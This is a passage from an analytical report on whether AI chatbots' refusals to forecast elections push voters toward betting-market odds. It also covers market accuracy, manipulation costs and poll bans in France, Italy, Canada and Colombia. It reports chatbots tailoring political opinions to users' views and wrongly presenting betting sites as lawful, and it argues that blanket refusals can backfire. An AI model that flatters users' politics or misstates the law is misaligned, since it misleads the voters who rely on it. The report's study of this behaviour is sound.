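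- Mistral's chatbot became less confident, by about one point on a five-point scale, when the company moved the account to a new interface. The lower confidence lasted for the rest of the month.
- Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data on six days, and on those days it wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less consequential.

The chatbots' overall judgments stayed fairly stable, and none of these ratings is an election forecast. But the first two changes amount to more hedging, and a similar change could make election forecasts more cautious halfway through a campaign. Two voters who asked the same question a week apart would then get different answers by accident, not because a developer randomized them. Hedging can also increase gradually, as *Changing Tunes* (2026) found when it tracked how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models answered 200 political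 questions over 36 weeks. A one-day test of refusals is therefore weak evidence of what voters saw over a whole campaign.

### Older models, no public chatbots and short answers

Cen and colleagues tested only models from before July 2024, so their results describe an earlier generation. There is less need to infer forecasts from current chatbots, because most will discuss who is winning an election when asked.

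The team also used programming interfaces instead of the public chatbots. At the time, most chatbots limited how many questions a user could ask, and many tailored answers to earlier conversations, so a fair test would have needed new accounts every day. The difference matters most for Google. In 2024 the Gemini app gave a fixed reply to questions that named a politician, but Gemini 1.0 Pro answered many such questions through the programming interface. Most of the exit-poll questions mention Harris, Trump or Biden, so the app's filter would have blocked them too. Such a crude filter can remove implied forecasts along with direct ones, but it also blocks a great deal of harmless information. A refusal learned in training may cover only questions that look like requests for a prediction.

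To save money, the researchers cut off every answer at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. An answer that began with caveats could therefore look like a refusal even if a prediction would have followed. The limit cut off many answers from models with added search before they addressed the question.

The study did not measure any effect on users. Podimata, who co-wrote it, told Kulp that researchers should repeat it at every American election (*MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, 2025).

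### Refusals in longer conversations

Cen and colleagues asked each question once and did not follow up, so they could not see whether models would keep refusing as a conversation continued. Models that refused to recommend candidates to NPR in November 2026 often did so later in the conversation, a pattern that researchers at Innovating for the Public Good call "leaky refusals". The pattern may not hold for forecasts, because a developer may train a model to restrict recommendations more than forecasts, or the reverse.

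Refusals can also depend on who is asking. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between six AI systems and scripted users, who revealed their politics, asked for the system's position on a topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and with almost nobody else. Google's Gemma 4 refused everyone, while GPT-5.5 answered and leaned towards each user's own view. All six systems adapted their opinion of pineapple on pizza to the user, so inability does not explain their restraint on abortion.

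These were requests for opinions, and nobody has run the same test with forecasts. If refusals to forecast also vary with the user, an audit with a single neutral persona could record a firm refusal even though some voters get a prediction. Reach would then be above zero and concentrated among people with particular political views, whose turnout might respond differently from the wider electorate's.

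## Betting markets as the substitute source in the 2026 midterms

A voter who got no forecast from a chatbot during the 2026 midterms could find one for almost any congressional race on Kalshi or Polymarket, the prediction markets where most of the betting took place. When polls closed in Florida's race for governor, a contract paying $1 if Republican Byron Donalds won cost 66 cents, which implies a 66% chance of winning, according to WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026). Donalds won by 1.3 points, with about 50.7% of the votes cast for the top two candidates. A 66% chance of winning is consistent with a margin that narrow, but someone who mistook the 66% for a vote share would have expected a landslide.

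The harm from displacement depends on how many users look at a price like this after an AI refuses to answer, how accurate the price is, and whether they read it correctly.

### How users reach a market price

Some users get betting market prices from the chatbot itself, without a refusal, since all seven AI products that Innovating for the Public Good tested commonly cited betting sites. Tim Chambers, whose firm Dewey Square Group did the research, told NPR that people who asked who was winning "would get pointed to betting market content" rather than to pollsters, even though the test question also asked for the latest polls. The published research does not appear to give the number of answers about who was winning or the share of those that cited a market, so "commonly" could mean anything from a quarter of the answers to nearly all of them.

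Business deals make these citations more likely. Prem and Kshirsagar point out that Kalshi and Polymarket have both announced partnerships to put their data into results from Google, Perplexity and Grok. The researchers' test question about betting on the Texas Senate race named no site, so the chatbots brought up Kalshi and Polymarket on their own. In 37 of the 50 runs, the chatbot presented the site as a lawful place to bet. Texas law makes betting on elections a misdemeanor, and every chatbot mentioned the ban when the researchers asked about it directly. However, someone who asks where to bet will naturally hear about betting sites, so the test is weaker evidence of what chatbots tell voters who only want to know who is ahead.

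Other users would have to find a betting market on their own after a chatbot refuses to give a forecast. No study of any chatbot or election appears to have measured how many do. A company could measure this by refusing a random sample of forecasting questions and surveying the users a day later, or a research firm could track the browsing of volunteers.

The closest evidence is about voters' general habits. In a poll of 1,000 likely voters by the crypto investment firm Paradigm and the pollster Echelon Insights, over a third already used prediction markets, including 19% who looked at the odds without betting (Bashir, 2026, *How Prediction Markets Are Becoming an Information Source for US Voters*). Many voters therefore know where to find the odds, but some of them would check even if a chatbot had answered, so those visits don't result from a refusal. The 60% displacement rate in the first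 section's table is an assumption, and the true rate could be far lower or higher.

### Who sets the price

Published totals for midterm betting differ. WGCU gives about $2.5 billion for Kalshi and $600 million for Polymarket over the whole cycle. The Pew Research Center counted $2.7 billion across both, spread over 34,000 contracts, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. That money was spread much more thinly than in 2024, when a presidential race was on the ballot and Pew counted $8.5 billion on 2,300 contracts.

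Trading was also spread very unevenly. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 contracts on congressional races up to August 10. On Kalshi, 50 of the 470 races accounted for 95% of the money. On Polymarket, 87% of the contracts had drawn less than $10,000 each. Trading on the same race could also differ widely between the two sites. WGCU found $44 million of trading on the Florida governor's race on Kalshi and $141,000 on Polymarket.

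The top 1% of Polymarket wallets accounted for 68% of trading volume in its congressional markets, and ten wallets accounted for 17%. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher. Outsiders can't do the same calculation for Kalshi, the larger site, because it has no public wallet records.

Prices in a market dominated by a few traders can still be accurate if those traders are the best informed, because their trades bring good information into the price. After the election, the collective found that the top 1% of Polymarket accounts had taken 91% of the midterm profits, about $23 million, while everyone else lost a combined $15 million, CBS News reported. This is consistent with a skilled minority correcting the errors of a careless majority, but luck would produce some of the same pattern, because a few people in any large group of gamblers come out far ahead.

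Concentration does undermine the idea that a market price represents a broad public. The election analyst Nathaniel Rakich told the Columbia Journalism Review that a price reflects the conventional wisdom of people who bet on elections, who, unlike a poll's respondents, are not a representative sample.

### Accuracy against the November results

Kalshi's favorites won most races even three months out, by WGCU's count, and the record improved a little as the election approached.

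| When the price was taken | Senate | House | Governors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 30 of 34 | 384 of 409 | 31 of 34 |
| One month before | 31 of 34 | 389 of 409 | 31 of 34 |
| One week before | 31 of 34 | 391 of 409 | 33 of 34 |
| One day before | 32 of 34 | 395 of 409 | 33 of 34 |
| Polls closed | 33 of 34 | 400 of 409 | 33 of 34 |

WGCU's figure of 97% accuracy for Kalshi in Senate races matches the last row. Kalshi's own figure, based on prices from 5 p.m. on Election Day, was 94%, according to UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*. The earlier prices matter more for reflexivity, because a price at the close of polls comes too late to affect anyone's vote.

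Counts like these overstate the markets' forecasting skill, because most House seats are safe and anyone who follows politics can predict who will win them. Ross Dalke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made this point to The Hill, and added that the first figures covered only races with a declared winner, which may be easier to predict.

A fairer test compares the markets' probabilities with those from other forecasters. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports that the New York Times did this and found that markets were no more accurate than poll-based forecasts for most of the campaign, but became more accurate near Election Day as the polls grew outdated. Kalshi says in its own report that it was 75% more accurate than poll models in close races, but it used prices from 9 a.m. on Election Day, when markets have their greatest advantage.

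*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared market-based forecasts of the 2024 elections with poll-based models. It scored them by the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened, so a perfect score is zero and a constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. Every market-based forecaster beat every poll-based model in the presidential race. Kalshi also beat the models in the state and Senate races, but not in House districts, where its contracts ran for only six days and attracted little money. The national presidential race has only one outcome, however, so a market that leaned towards Trump for months would score well on each of those days whether its traders were skilled or lucky.

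Betting markets did worse in a broader study of 2024. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports that Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 contracts and found that prices pointed to the right outcome 78% of the time on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt, which had much less money and tight limits on each trader's position, was the most accurate site. Some of this gap reflects what the sites offered. Polymarket in particular sold contracts on matters such as a candidate's exact winning margin, or whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech, and Good Authority notes that these niche contracts were the least accurate. A voter who wants to know who will win would not normally look at them.

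Betting markets' most embarrassing misses have been in primaries. Angie Nixon won Florida's Democratic Senate primary in August by more than ten points after trading at about 5% on Kalshi, according to HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot*. Fortune (2026) reported that Spencer Pratt finished third in the Los Angeles mayoral race after traders gave him about a 75% chance of reaching the runoff, and that Representative Thomas Massie lost his Kentucky primary despite similar odds. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) notes that The Wall Street Journal also cited surprises in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin.

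Lists of misses prove little by themselves, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, checked Kalshi's prices from the day before each of 645 primaries against the results. In the competitive ones, underdogs won roughly 30% more often than their prices implied. At that rate, an underdog priced at 20 cents would win about 26% of the time, which is a real but not huge bias. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found the opposite in political contracts as a whole, where prices sit too close to 50% and favorites win more often than their prices imply. Both findings can be right if competitive primaries, where polls are scarce, differ from other political contracts.

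Polls were also inaccurate in 2026. They missed the national margin by about 5 points and the margin in Texas by about 10, political scientist Sean Ewing told WGCU. Ewing thinks bettors rely on polls, which would explain why polls and markets are often wrong together. Jaime reports in *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?* that the polling average in South Carolina's Senate race had Republican Darline Graham Nordon ahead by more than 2 points, and Polymarket's price gave her a 67.5% chance of winning. She lost by more than 4 points.

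A user who turns to betting markets after an AI model refuses to forecast a race is not getting a less accurate forecast if the race is a well-traded general election contest in the last weeks of the campaign. The markets may well be less accurate for a primary or a little-traded House district.

### How cheaply a trader can move a price

Defenders of prediction markets usually argue that traders lose money when they are wrong. Brian Jacobsen, an economic strategist, told Reuters that markets combine the views of people with "an incentive to be right, not just to express an opinion" (*Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*, 2026). The same incentive should defeat manipulation, because anyone who pushes a price too high gives others a chance to profit by pushing it back down.

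Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a site where users at the time bet for charity and reputation. For each of 817 contracts, they randomly chose to place a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, place one that lowered it by 5, or do nothing. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60. Other traders partly reversed the changes, quickly in the first week and slowly after that, but prices still differed in the expected direction after 60 days.

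In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a false price can last because traders treat the current price partly as information about what others know. The false price changes some traders' beliefs and then looks less false to them. A 5-point shift may have lasted because it was small enough to seem plausible. Contracts recovered better if they had more traders or also existed on another site, where traders could check the odds.

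Manifold sets prices with a formula, so the cost of moving a price is easy to calculate. The site holds a reserve of "yes" shares and a reserve of "no" shares, and each purchase must leave the product of the two unchanged. The price of "yes" is the "no" reserve divided by the total of both reserves. With 100 shares in each reserve, the price is 50%, and a purchase costing about 10.6 units raises it to 55%. With 10,000 in each, the same increase costs about 1,055 units, so prices are harder to move in markets that hold more money.

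Many midterm contracts had little protection against manipulation. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective calculated that $100 would move the price by 5 cents or more in 69% of Polymarket contracts with less than $10,000 of trading and live orders. In June, Fortune (2026) described how candidates who bet on themselves could look stronger than they are, which could win them better press coverage and persuade voters that they can win.

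A chatbot that cites a betting market makes this kind of manipulation more worthwhile, because it repeats the price to everyone who asks about the race. Few people would visit the page for an obscure House race themselves. With the first section's illustrative response strength of 0.2 and reach of 0.5, pushing the price by 5 cents would move the result by 0.5 points if readers mistook the change for 5 points of vote share. Actual reach in a minor race would be much lower. Most thinly traded races also aren't close enough for half a point to matter, so the danger is in close House races that bettors have overlooked.

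Market prices express uncertainty in one sense, because each price is itself a probability. But a price doesn't show how many people have bet, and 80% of Polymarket's congressional contracts had 100 wallets or fewer. A chatbot could state the trading volume beside the price, but nobody appears to have recorded how often chatbots do.

### How good AI forecasts are now

A refusal hurts a user most when the chatbot's forecast would have been better than the substitute. AI forecasts have improved quickly. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that several AI systems' scores on its ForecastBench test were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system came from the startup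 Cassi AI, with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares each new AI system with human forecasts from 2024. The institute uses a statistical extrapolation to account for the time difference, and agrees that this becomes less reliable over time. The Metaculus Cup avoids the problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions over the same four months. On September 5 an AI system won it for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, but AI forecasts are clearly competitive with very good human ones.

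These are mostly specialized systems that break a question into parts, search for recent information and combine several models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

The comparison with market prices matters more for displacement than the comparison with people. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the current price before they answer. Dominus (2026) checked in August whether any forecaster improved on that price. Of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been shown. After a correction for the number of tests, none reliably beat it, including Cassi's best entry and the superforecasters.

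Some AI systems do make money against the markets. One of the developers of the forecasting startup Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is largely compatible with AI systems' weaker results on benchmarks, because a trader can wait for the few prices that look badly wrong, while a benchmark scores every question. That return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of how typical AI traders perform.

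The benchmark covers many subjects besides elections, but it suggests that a user who relies on the price in a busy market instead of a good AI forecast loses little accuracy. That price may itself reflect AI forecasts. AI systems increasingly trade on both sites, and Preseen's other founder expects them to dominate soon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If traders use a company's model to decide what to buy, the model's estimate of an election could reach voters through the market price even if the company refuses to forecast the election.

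### When refusing increases the effect

In the first section's table, an accurate chatbot forecast moves the vote by 0.22 points, while a refusal moves it by 0.48 points if it sends 60% of users to a forecast of 58%.

The 58% is realistic if people mistake a chance of winning for a vote share. Polymarket's final 2024 price for Trump was about 58%, and Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren’t Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) said the market had predicted a Trump win "by 58 to 42 percent", which sounds like an election result. Jaime makes the reverse mistake and turns Jon Ossoff's 52% in the Georgia polls into a "52% chance". If journalists who cover the subject confuse the two numbers, some voters surely do too.

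Call the displacement rate d. Refusing reduces the effect only if:

d < (accurate forecast − 50) / (substitute forecast − 50)

With an accurate forecast of 52.2% and a substitute of 58%, the limit is 2.2 divided by 8, or about 28%. Reach and response strength scale both sides equally and cancel out, so the limit can be calculated even though nobody knows the response strength. The limit falls as the substitute gets further from 50%, from 44% for a substitute of 55% to 22% for one of 60% and 11% for one of 70%. If the substitute is no further from 50% than the accurate forecast, refusing can't make things worse at any displacement rate.

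The table shows the same formula applied to real races, with the final result as the accurate forecast and on the assumption that every displaced user reads the market price as a vote share. The Senate prices and results are from Jaime, and the Florida figures are from WGCU.

| Race and winner | Market price | Share of the top two candidates' votes | Refusing backfires above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate, Talarico | 67% | 56.2% | 36% displaced |
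| Kansas Senate, Hamilton | 61.5% | 52.5% | 22% displaced |
| Georgia Senate, Ossoff | 95% | 59.0% | 20% displaced |
| Michigan Senate, El-Sayed | 70% | 53.5% | 17% displaced |
| Ohio Senate, Brown | 70% | 52.5% | 13% displaced |
| Florida governor, Donalds | 66% | 50.7% | 4% displaced |

In Florida, the closest race, an accurate forecast would have been so near 50% that it could hardly have influenced anyone, while the betting market price still showed a clear favorite. Refusals are therefore most likely to backfire in close races, where a small effect could matter. However, a chatbot would have had trouble giving an accurate forecast for Florida, because the polls there were also far off.

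A market price can also favor the losing candidate. Polymarket's price implied a 59% chance that Republican Ashley Hinson would win Iowa's Senate race, but Democrat Josh Turek won. Someone who read the price as a vote share would have expected Turek to get 41%. If 60% of refused users are displaced, with the same illustrative reach and response, that misreading lowers support for a candidate in Turek's position by 0.54 points. Turek won by far more than that, but a candidate with baseline support of 50.3% would drop to about 49.8% and lose. An accurate chatbot answer would not have changed the winner.

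All of these limits assume that every displaced user misreads the price, which is too pessimistic. If forecasts of a candidate's vote share have a typical error of 4 points, and the errors follow a bell curve, a 58% chance of winning corresponds to an expected vote share of only 50.8%. If displaced users understand this, refusing reduces the effect even when all of them look up the price. At a displacement rate of 60%, refusing backfires only if more than about 40% of displaced users misread the price. For a price of 70%, that threshold is 9%. The share of users who misread the price therefore matters as much as the displacement rate. How strongly people react to each source also matters. If voters respond half as strongly to a betting price as to a chatbot, the 28% limit doubles to 56%.

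The calculation so far compares refusal with a chatbot that gives an accurate vote share, but many chatbots in 2026 cited a market instead. If a chatbot repeats the 58% price to everyone who asks, and all of them misread it, the vote moves by 0.8 points. Refusing would cut that to 0.48 points at a displacement rate of 60%. It would help at any rate below 100%, because refused users would at worst find the same price the chatbot would have shown them. Giving an accurate expected vote share would cut the effect further, to 0.22 points.

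## Bans on publishing polls before an election

Poll bans are the longest-running test of withholding forecasts from a whole electorate, because a law can stop every publisher in a country. When only a chatbot declines to forecast a race, pollsters and betting markets still publish. WAPOR and ESOMAR, the international associations of pollsters and market researchers, asked practitioners in 157 countries about such laws for WAPOR's *Freedom to Publish Opinion Polls 2023* (2023), the latest survey of its kind. In 46% of the countries, or about 72, the law restricted the publication of polls before an election. Another 24 countries allowed no election polling at all.

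The share of countries with bans rose from 20% in 1984 to a peak of 55% in 2017, according to figures in *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (Frankovic and Jodice, 2024). This trend is rough, because the first survey covered 45 countries. Most bans are short, but about half of those in Latin America last a week or more, compared with fewer than one in five in Europe. Thirteen countries have bans of at least two weeks.

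### France's one-week ban

Gélard (2002), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Lois constitutionnelles*, a report for the French Senate, traced France's ban on publishing polls before an election partly to an episode just before the 1974 presidential runoff. François Mitterrand and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing were almost level in the polls, and both campaign managers wanted to keep a new poll out of the newspaper France-Soir. The acting president asked the paper not to publish it, and the paper complied, although no law required it to.

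The law of July 19, 1977 barred everyone from publishing, broadcasting or commenting on election polls in the week before each round of voting and on the day itself. Pollsters could still conduct surveys, so a party could pay for a private poll and read it. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, later explained the law's purpose in a passage that the government quoted to the Assemblée nationale. Legislators had wanted to keep a possibly mistaken estimate of the candidates' chances from influencing voters when there was no time left to correct it. In 2024, Google worried about mistakes but did not mention their effect on votes. The French reasoning covers both, and it concerns inaccurate forecasts, which are the kind that can change the winner under the reaction rule.

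The ban was effective only while French publishers controlled what French voters could read. In the week before the 1995 presidential runoff, the Swiss newspaper La Tribune de Genève put a poll on its website. During the 1997 parliamentary elections, CNN International carried poll results on its English-language teletext service, which French cable subscribers could receive. Several French newspapers, including Libération and Le Parisien, told their readers which foreign websites had the polls, and some papers printed the polls themselves.

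Evasion depended on how much people cared about the contest. France's polling commission knew of no poll published during the forbidden week before the 2001 municipal elections. Gélard also objected that citizens had unequal access to the leaks, since only those with the right technology could see them.

French courts disagreed about whether the ban was lawful. The Cour de cassation, the highest court for criminal cases, upheld it in 1996. A Paris court ruled against it in December 1998 in cases over the 1997 polls, and an appeal court reversed those rulings in June 2000. On September 4, 2001, the Cour de cassation changed its position and ruled that the ban restricted the freedom to receive and share information more than the European Convention on Human Rights allowed. The European Audiovisual Observatory called this a "remarkable volte face". According to Gélard, one argument against the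 ban was that foreign outlets could publish online what French ones could not.

The ruling left prosecutors with no usable penalty even for a poll published on election day. Parliament responded with a law of February 19, 2002, that shortened the ban to the day of each round and the day before. The bill also strengthened the polling commission's power to order prominent corrections. If a misleading poll came from abroad, the commission could have French public broadcasters air the correction. These changes addressed the original worry that a false forecast would appear too late to be corrected, while letting accurate polls circulate for most of the final week.

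### Disguised polls in Italy

Article 8 of an Italian law of February 22, 2000 bans publishing polls in the 15 days before an election. Agcom (2008), the communications regulator, reminded broadcasters and newspapers that the ban covers old polls as well as new ones.

Italian bloggers have evaded Italy's ban by disguising polls as jokes. Before the 2013 general election, the site notapolitica.it reported polls as illegal horse races and called the polling companies "hippodromes", while other writers presented the candidates as cardinals, according to IOL. Quartz found similar disguises before the 2016 constitutional referendum. Bloomberg's *`Burlesque' Runs in Fake Horse Race Dodging Italy Poll Blackout* (2018) describes races that two bloggers, Andrea Mancia and Simone Bressan, wrote up that year, in which a horse called Burlesque and his stable stood for Silvio Berlusconi and his centre-right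 coalition.

Some of these races probably passed on real polls accurately, but readers couldn't check. French law requires a published poll to name the pollster and the buyer and to give the sample size and dates. A horse race with invented names for the pollsters can't openly give these details, so a party could slip in a false result with little risk of exposure. Even when its number is right, a disguised poll is less open about uncertainty than the poll it copies.

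A ban also leaves voters with old forecasts. The last legal polls before the 2016 referendum, dated November 18, put "no" ahead by two to ten points. Voters could remember those figures for the next two weeks, whatever happened in the campaign. WAPOR points out that polls become more accurate as election day approaches, so a ban keeps the most accurate ones from being published.

During a ban, an outdated poll can do the same harm as a wrong one. If late events put a trailing candidate narrowly ahead, voters still reacting to the old poll could make her lose an election she would have won with a new poll. The ban does more good when the late polls would be wrong, but nobody can know in advance whether they will be.

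### The courts' reasons in Canada and Colombia

Canada banned the publication of new polls in the last 72 hours of a federal campaign. The newspaper companies Thomson and Southam challenged the ban and lost in two Ontario courts. In *Thomson Newspapers Co. et al. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in their favor by five votes to three.

The government defended the ban by arguing that voters needed a quiet period to reflect before they voted. It also argued that a misleading poll could appear too late for rival pollsters and journalists to expose it. With a three-day gap, critics could examine every poll before anyone voted.

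The majority rejected the first argument. Justice Bastarache found the idea that the state should shield voters from information that might influence them "gravely insulting", a phrase that Canada Watch's *Horse race of another kind* (1999) used as a heading. The majority accepted that late, inaccurate polls were a problem, but thought a complete ban was the wrong remedy because it suppressed good polls along with bad ones. Parliament could have required publishers to disclose their polling methods so that readers could judge the polls' quality. The majority considered the ban's benefits speculative and the loss of information to voters serious. The dissenting judges would have given Parliament more leeway to impose a short ban that helped voters assess the polls. Canada later confined its ban to polling day, according to OSCE/ODIHR, Europe's main election-monitoring body.

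No constitution requires a private company to have its chatbot answer questions, so the ruling has no legal bearing on refusals. The majority's objection to the breadth of the ban still applies, because a filter that blocks every question about who will win also blocks sound forecasts. The judges preferred telling readers how reliable a number is, which is a form of hedging.

A 2025 Colombian law banned polls on voting intention until three months before candidates began to register. The Constitutional Court struck this down on June 3, 2026, in a decision that became public on November 17, according to Infobae's *Estos son los cambios en las encuestas preelectorales tras importante fallo* (2026). The Colombian judges were more sympathetic than the Canadian majority to a period of reflection, and thought a ban just before the vote would be easier to justify. But they warned that a long ban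 could encourage rumours and figures with no statistical basis, according to Blu Radio's *Corte Constitucional tumbó restricción impuesta a las encuestas de intención de voto*. They favoured addressing the possible effects of polls with more information, better statistics and a variety of sources.

While Colombia's law was in force, two presidential hopefuls, Vicky Dávila and Abelardo de la Espriella, shared screenshots of Polymarket odds that showed them ahead. The odds were a weak substitute for polls because only 82 accounts had traded in that market. One of those accounts had put up 40% of the money and had gotten De la Espriella added to the list of candidates, according to Infobae's *Estos son los candidatos a la Presidencia favoritos en las apuestas* (2025).

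The poll law may not be the cause of this. Excélsior's *Apuestas sobre elecciones en Brasil se convierten en falsos sondeos* describes supporters of Flávio Bolsonaro spreading Polymarket odds in the same way during the 2026 campaign, although Brazil had banned the betting site and not the polls. Distrust of pollsters and odds that favor their candidate may be enough to make supporters share them.

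### Leaks on election day

After France shortened its ban, the only valuable figures still kept secret were the estimates that polling companies produce on election day. By 2012 the companies had early figures at about 5 p.m., while polling stations in the big cities stayed open until 8 p.m. French media had to wait until the last stations closed, but Belgian and Swiss news sites did not. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) reports that so many French people looked for the figures in 2007 that several of those sites crashed, and that results were again available online before voting ended in 2012. The paper argues that Twitter and Facebook have made such leaks much harder to control. In Germany, exit polls from regional elections appeared on Twitter before voting ended in August 2009, despite fines of up to €50,000.

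The official estimates that French television shows at 8 p.m. are very accurate. In the six presidential runoffs from 1981 to 2012, the main public channel's estimate of the winner's share was never off by more than 0.64 points. First rounds are harder to estimate. In 2012 the channel put Marine Le Pen on 20%, and she got 17.9%. The 8 p.m. estimates use votes already counted at polling stations that close at 6 p.m. Figures leaked at 5 p.m. come out before those votes are counted, so they are probably less accurate, though Morton and colleagues did not measure the leaks' accuracy.

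### Voting after the result was known

Morton and colleagues studied how this kind of information affects voters in Guadeloupe, Martinique, French Guiana, Saint Pierre and Miquelon, and French Polynesia, who elect the same president as voters in mainland France. Until 2005, these territories voted on the same Sunday as the mainland, but hours later because of the time difference. The mainland estimates reached French Polynesia at 9 a.m. local time and the territories near the Americas at about 2 p.m., so many people in these territories knew who had won before they voted.

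A 2003 change to the constitution allowed these territories to vote on Saturday instead, from 2005. The overseas ministry explained that knowing the mainland result was likely to raise abstention and might influence people's choices.

The researchers compared these western territories with the eastern ones, such as New Caledonia, which had always voted before the mainland result was known. This controls for changes that affected all the overseas territories equally, such as a more exciting campaign.

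| Average turnout | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories, which knew the result only in 2002 | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
| Eastern territories, which knew it in neither year | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

The published estimate is that turnout rose by 11 points more in the west, though these rounded averages give 10. Knowing the result seems to have kept about one registered voter in nine at home. Estimates ranged from 6 to 18 points when the analysis used all six elections from 1981 to 2012 and added the mainland.

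Something else that happened in the western territories between 2002 and 2007 could explain the effect. The 2002 election was unusual because Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right unexpectedly reached the runoff and a candidate from French Guiana stood in the first round. Leaving out that first round gives a similar but less certain estimate of 9 points. The researchers found no clear change in parliamentary elections, where voters choose a local member and the mainland result doesn't settle who wins the seat. This is good evidence that the effect came from knowing that the presidential race was over, though the study is based on only five small territories and one change of date.

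The evidence on the winner's share is much weaker. Morton and colleagues compared the leading candidate's mainland margin with the same candidate's margin in the western territories. Before the reform, a bigger mainland lead was associated with a bigger lead in the territories. Afterwards the relationship reversed, and they conclude that voters who know the result are more likely to back the winner. They can't tell whether people switched candidates or the winner's supporters were more willing to turn out.

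However, the period after the reform contains only four rounds of voting, two in 2007 and two in 2012. The estimate implies that each extra point of a candidate's mainland lead went with about four points less for that candidate in the territories, which is hard to believe as an effect of knowing the mainland result. Different political preferences could produce the same pattern. Nicolas Sarkozy led the mainland by more in 2007 than François Hollande did in 2012, so if the territories preferred Hollande, a bigger mainland lead would go with a worse local result. The study is therefore weak evidence that a known result helps the winner, although it is strong evidence that a known result lowers turnout.

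### A known result and a forecast

A drop in turnout changes the vote shares only if one side loses a larger share of its voters than the other. Suppose 65 of every 100 registered voters turn out and the leader gets 52% of their votes. If 11 of those 65 stay home in the same proportions, the leader still gets 52%. If 7 of the 11 are the leader's supporters, the leader falls to 49.6%. If 7 of them support the trailing candidate, the leader rises to 55.2%. So an 11-point drop in turnout doesn't determine the size or sign of a, the response strength in the reaction rule.

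A chatbot's forecast also should not be expected to lower turnout by 11 points. The mainland has about 96% of the French population, and the western territories had only around 1.5% of the electorate. By the time their voters heard the mainland result, they could almost never change the outcome, so anyone who voted only to affect it had no reason to go. A forecast a week before an election leaves the race open. Even a candidate with a 90% chance of winning loses one time in ten, and a supporter who stays home may regret it. A forecast of a tight race might raise turnout.

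A chatbot comes closest to the French situation when it shows a live vote count to people who can still vote. In an American presidential election, a Californian could see eastern results in ChatGPT before voting. Research on this "West Coast effect" found barely any effect in 1964, but some studies of the 1980 election, when Jimmy Carter conceded before western polls closed, found lower turnout. Western states can also decide a close presidential election, which the French territories could hardly ever do.

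Exit polls leaked during voting seem to have a smaller effect than a known result. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* examined the presidential runoff between Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before French polling stations closed. After publication, turnout was 3 to 4 points lower than the researchers expected, and the drop was at first larger near the Belgian border. But similar dips had occurred at the same time of day in earlier elections, so the leak may not have caused some or all of the drop. The researchers found no clear benefit to either candidate, but could not rule out that the leak cut Macron's winning margin by about one point.

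### A national ban and one company's refusal

An AI company's refusal restricts only its own products, whereas poll bans restrict every domestic publisher, and polls have still leaked. In 1995, a French voter who wanted a banned poll needed an internet connection and had to know that a Swiss newspaper had published one. In 2026, a voter refused by one chatbot can ask another in seconds. The displacement rate used in the previous section's arithmetic is therefore probably higher for a refusal than for a national ban. The leaks don't provide a number for either, because crashed websites show heavy demand but not what share of voters got through.

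Publication bans and chatbot refusals also affect different people. A ban removes polls from front pages and evening news programmes, where voters see them without looking for them. It can therefore sharply reduce the number of people who see polls, even if every determined reader finds a leak. A chatbot's refusal doesn't change news coverage. It affects only people who have just asked for a forecast, and they are the most likely to look for one elsewhere.

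People who follow politics closely enough to look for a poll during a ban may also have firmer opinions than other voters. If so, the forecasts still available during a ban would change few votes. The evidence from the border departments in 2017 fits this explanation only loosely, because voters there may have known Belgian media well without being unusually political.

The quality of leaked forecasts depended on whether pollsters could keep working during the ban. French and Italian law allowed this, so a foreign newspaper or a blogger could pass on a professional poll. Colombia's law stopped the polling itself for part of the campaign, so there were no professional polls to leak. Chatbot refusals resemble the French and Italian cases because polls and betting prices remain available. Users may therefore find a forecast as good as the one the chatbot refused to give, provided that they find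 the poll itself and not someone's screenshot of it.

Chatbots could also weaken the bans that remain. A chatbot company based in another country is in a similar position to La Tribune de Genève in 1995. A chatbot with web search could find a foreign poll, or decode an Italian poll disguised as a horse race, for anyone who asks. Italian regulators have already asked online platforms for a quick way to report forbidden polls in the last 15 days before a vote, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. This approach would be much harder to apply to millions of private chatbot answers than to public posts, which officials can see and report.

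## Win probabilities, hedged wording and turnout

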